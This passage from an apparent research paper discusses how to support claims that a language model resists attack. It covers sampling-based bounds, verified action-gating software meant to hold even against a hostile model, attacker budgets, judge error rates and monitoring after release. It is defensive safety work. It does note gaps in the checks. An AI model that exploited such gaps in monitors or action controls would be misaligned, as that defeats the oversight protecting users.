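These experiments support the claim that joint training makes several models harder to attack. They provide an empirical guarantee, the weakest of the three classes that *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) describes. An empirical guarantee covers the inputs that someone tested, a distributional one covers inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and a universal one covers every possible case. A developer who needs more than test results can make a narrower claim and support it with stronger evidence.

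Restricting the inputs can make a universal claim possible. If a booking assistant accepts only menu choices, with 40,000 possible combinations, and always gives the same reply to the same choices, the developer can check every reply. With free text, the developer can't check every reply but can still specify a distribution, such as ordinary customer conversations, and sample from it. If a judge flags none of 3,000 randomly sampled conversations, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that it would flag fewer than one in 1,000 conversations from that distribution. Moon and Varshney cite several recent tools that calculate such limits for language models. Like limits based on randomly drawn opponents, these don't cover a deliberate attacker.

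Another option is to restrict what the model can do, which also covers deliberate attackers. Moon and Varshney verify the software between a model and the outside world. They let the model request any action, and prove that the software carries out only those that follow a fixed policy. The proof holds even if the model is far from optimal, or hostile. The guarantee applies to actions such as payments or file deletions, as long as every action passes through the verified software. It doesn't apply to the content of an answer, so it can't replace the tests for harmful text.

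For deliberate attacks on the text itself, the developer can state the attacker's budget, including the number of attempts, the length of the conversation and the access to the model's internals. Others can then test a claim such as "Attackers using these methods succeeded on 3% of requests within ten attempts" by repeating the attacks.

The calculation should include the judge's error rate. Suppose people label a sample of the trained model's answers and find that the judge flags 80% of the harmful ones. The limit of one flagged conversation in 1,000 then becomes one harmful conversation in 800, plus an allowance for uncertainty in the 80% estimate. The sample must come from the trained model because training can increase the judge's error rate.

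At a million conversations a day, one in 800 is 1,250 harmful conversations a day, so before release the developer has to decide whether that limit is acceptable. Monitoring can then show whether the limit still holds. If people review 3,000 random conversations a week, they should find about four harmful ones at that rate. Finding 30 would suggest that the users have changed or that someone has published a new attack, and the developer would have to withdraw the claim until new tests supported it.
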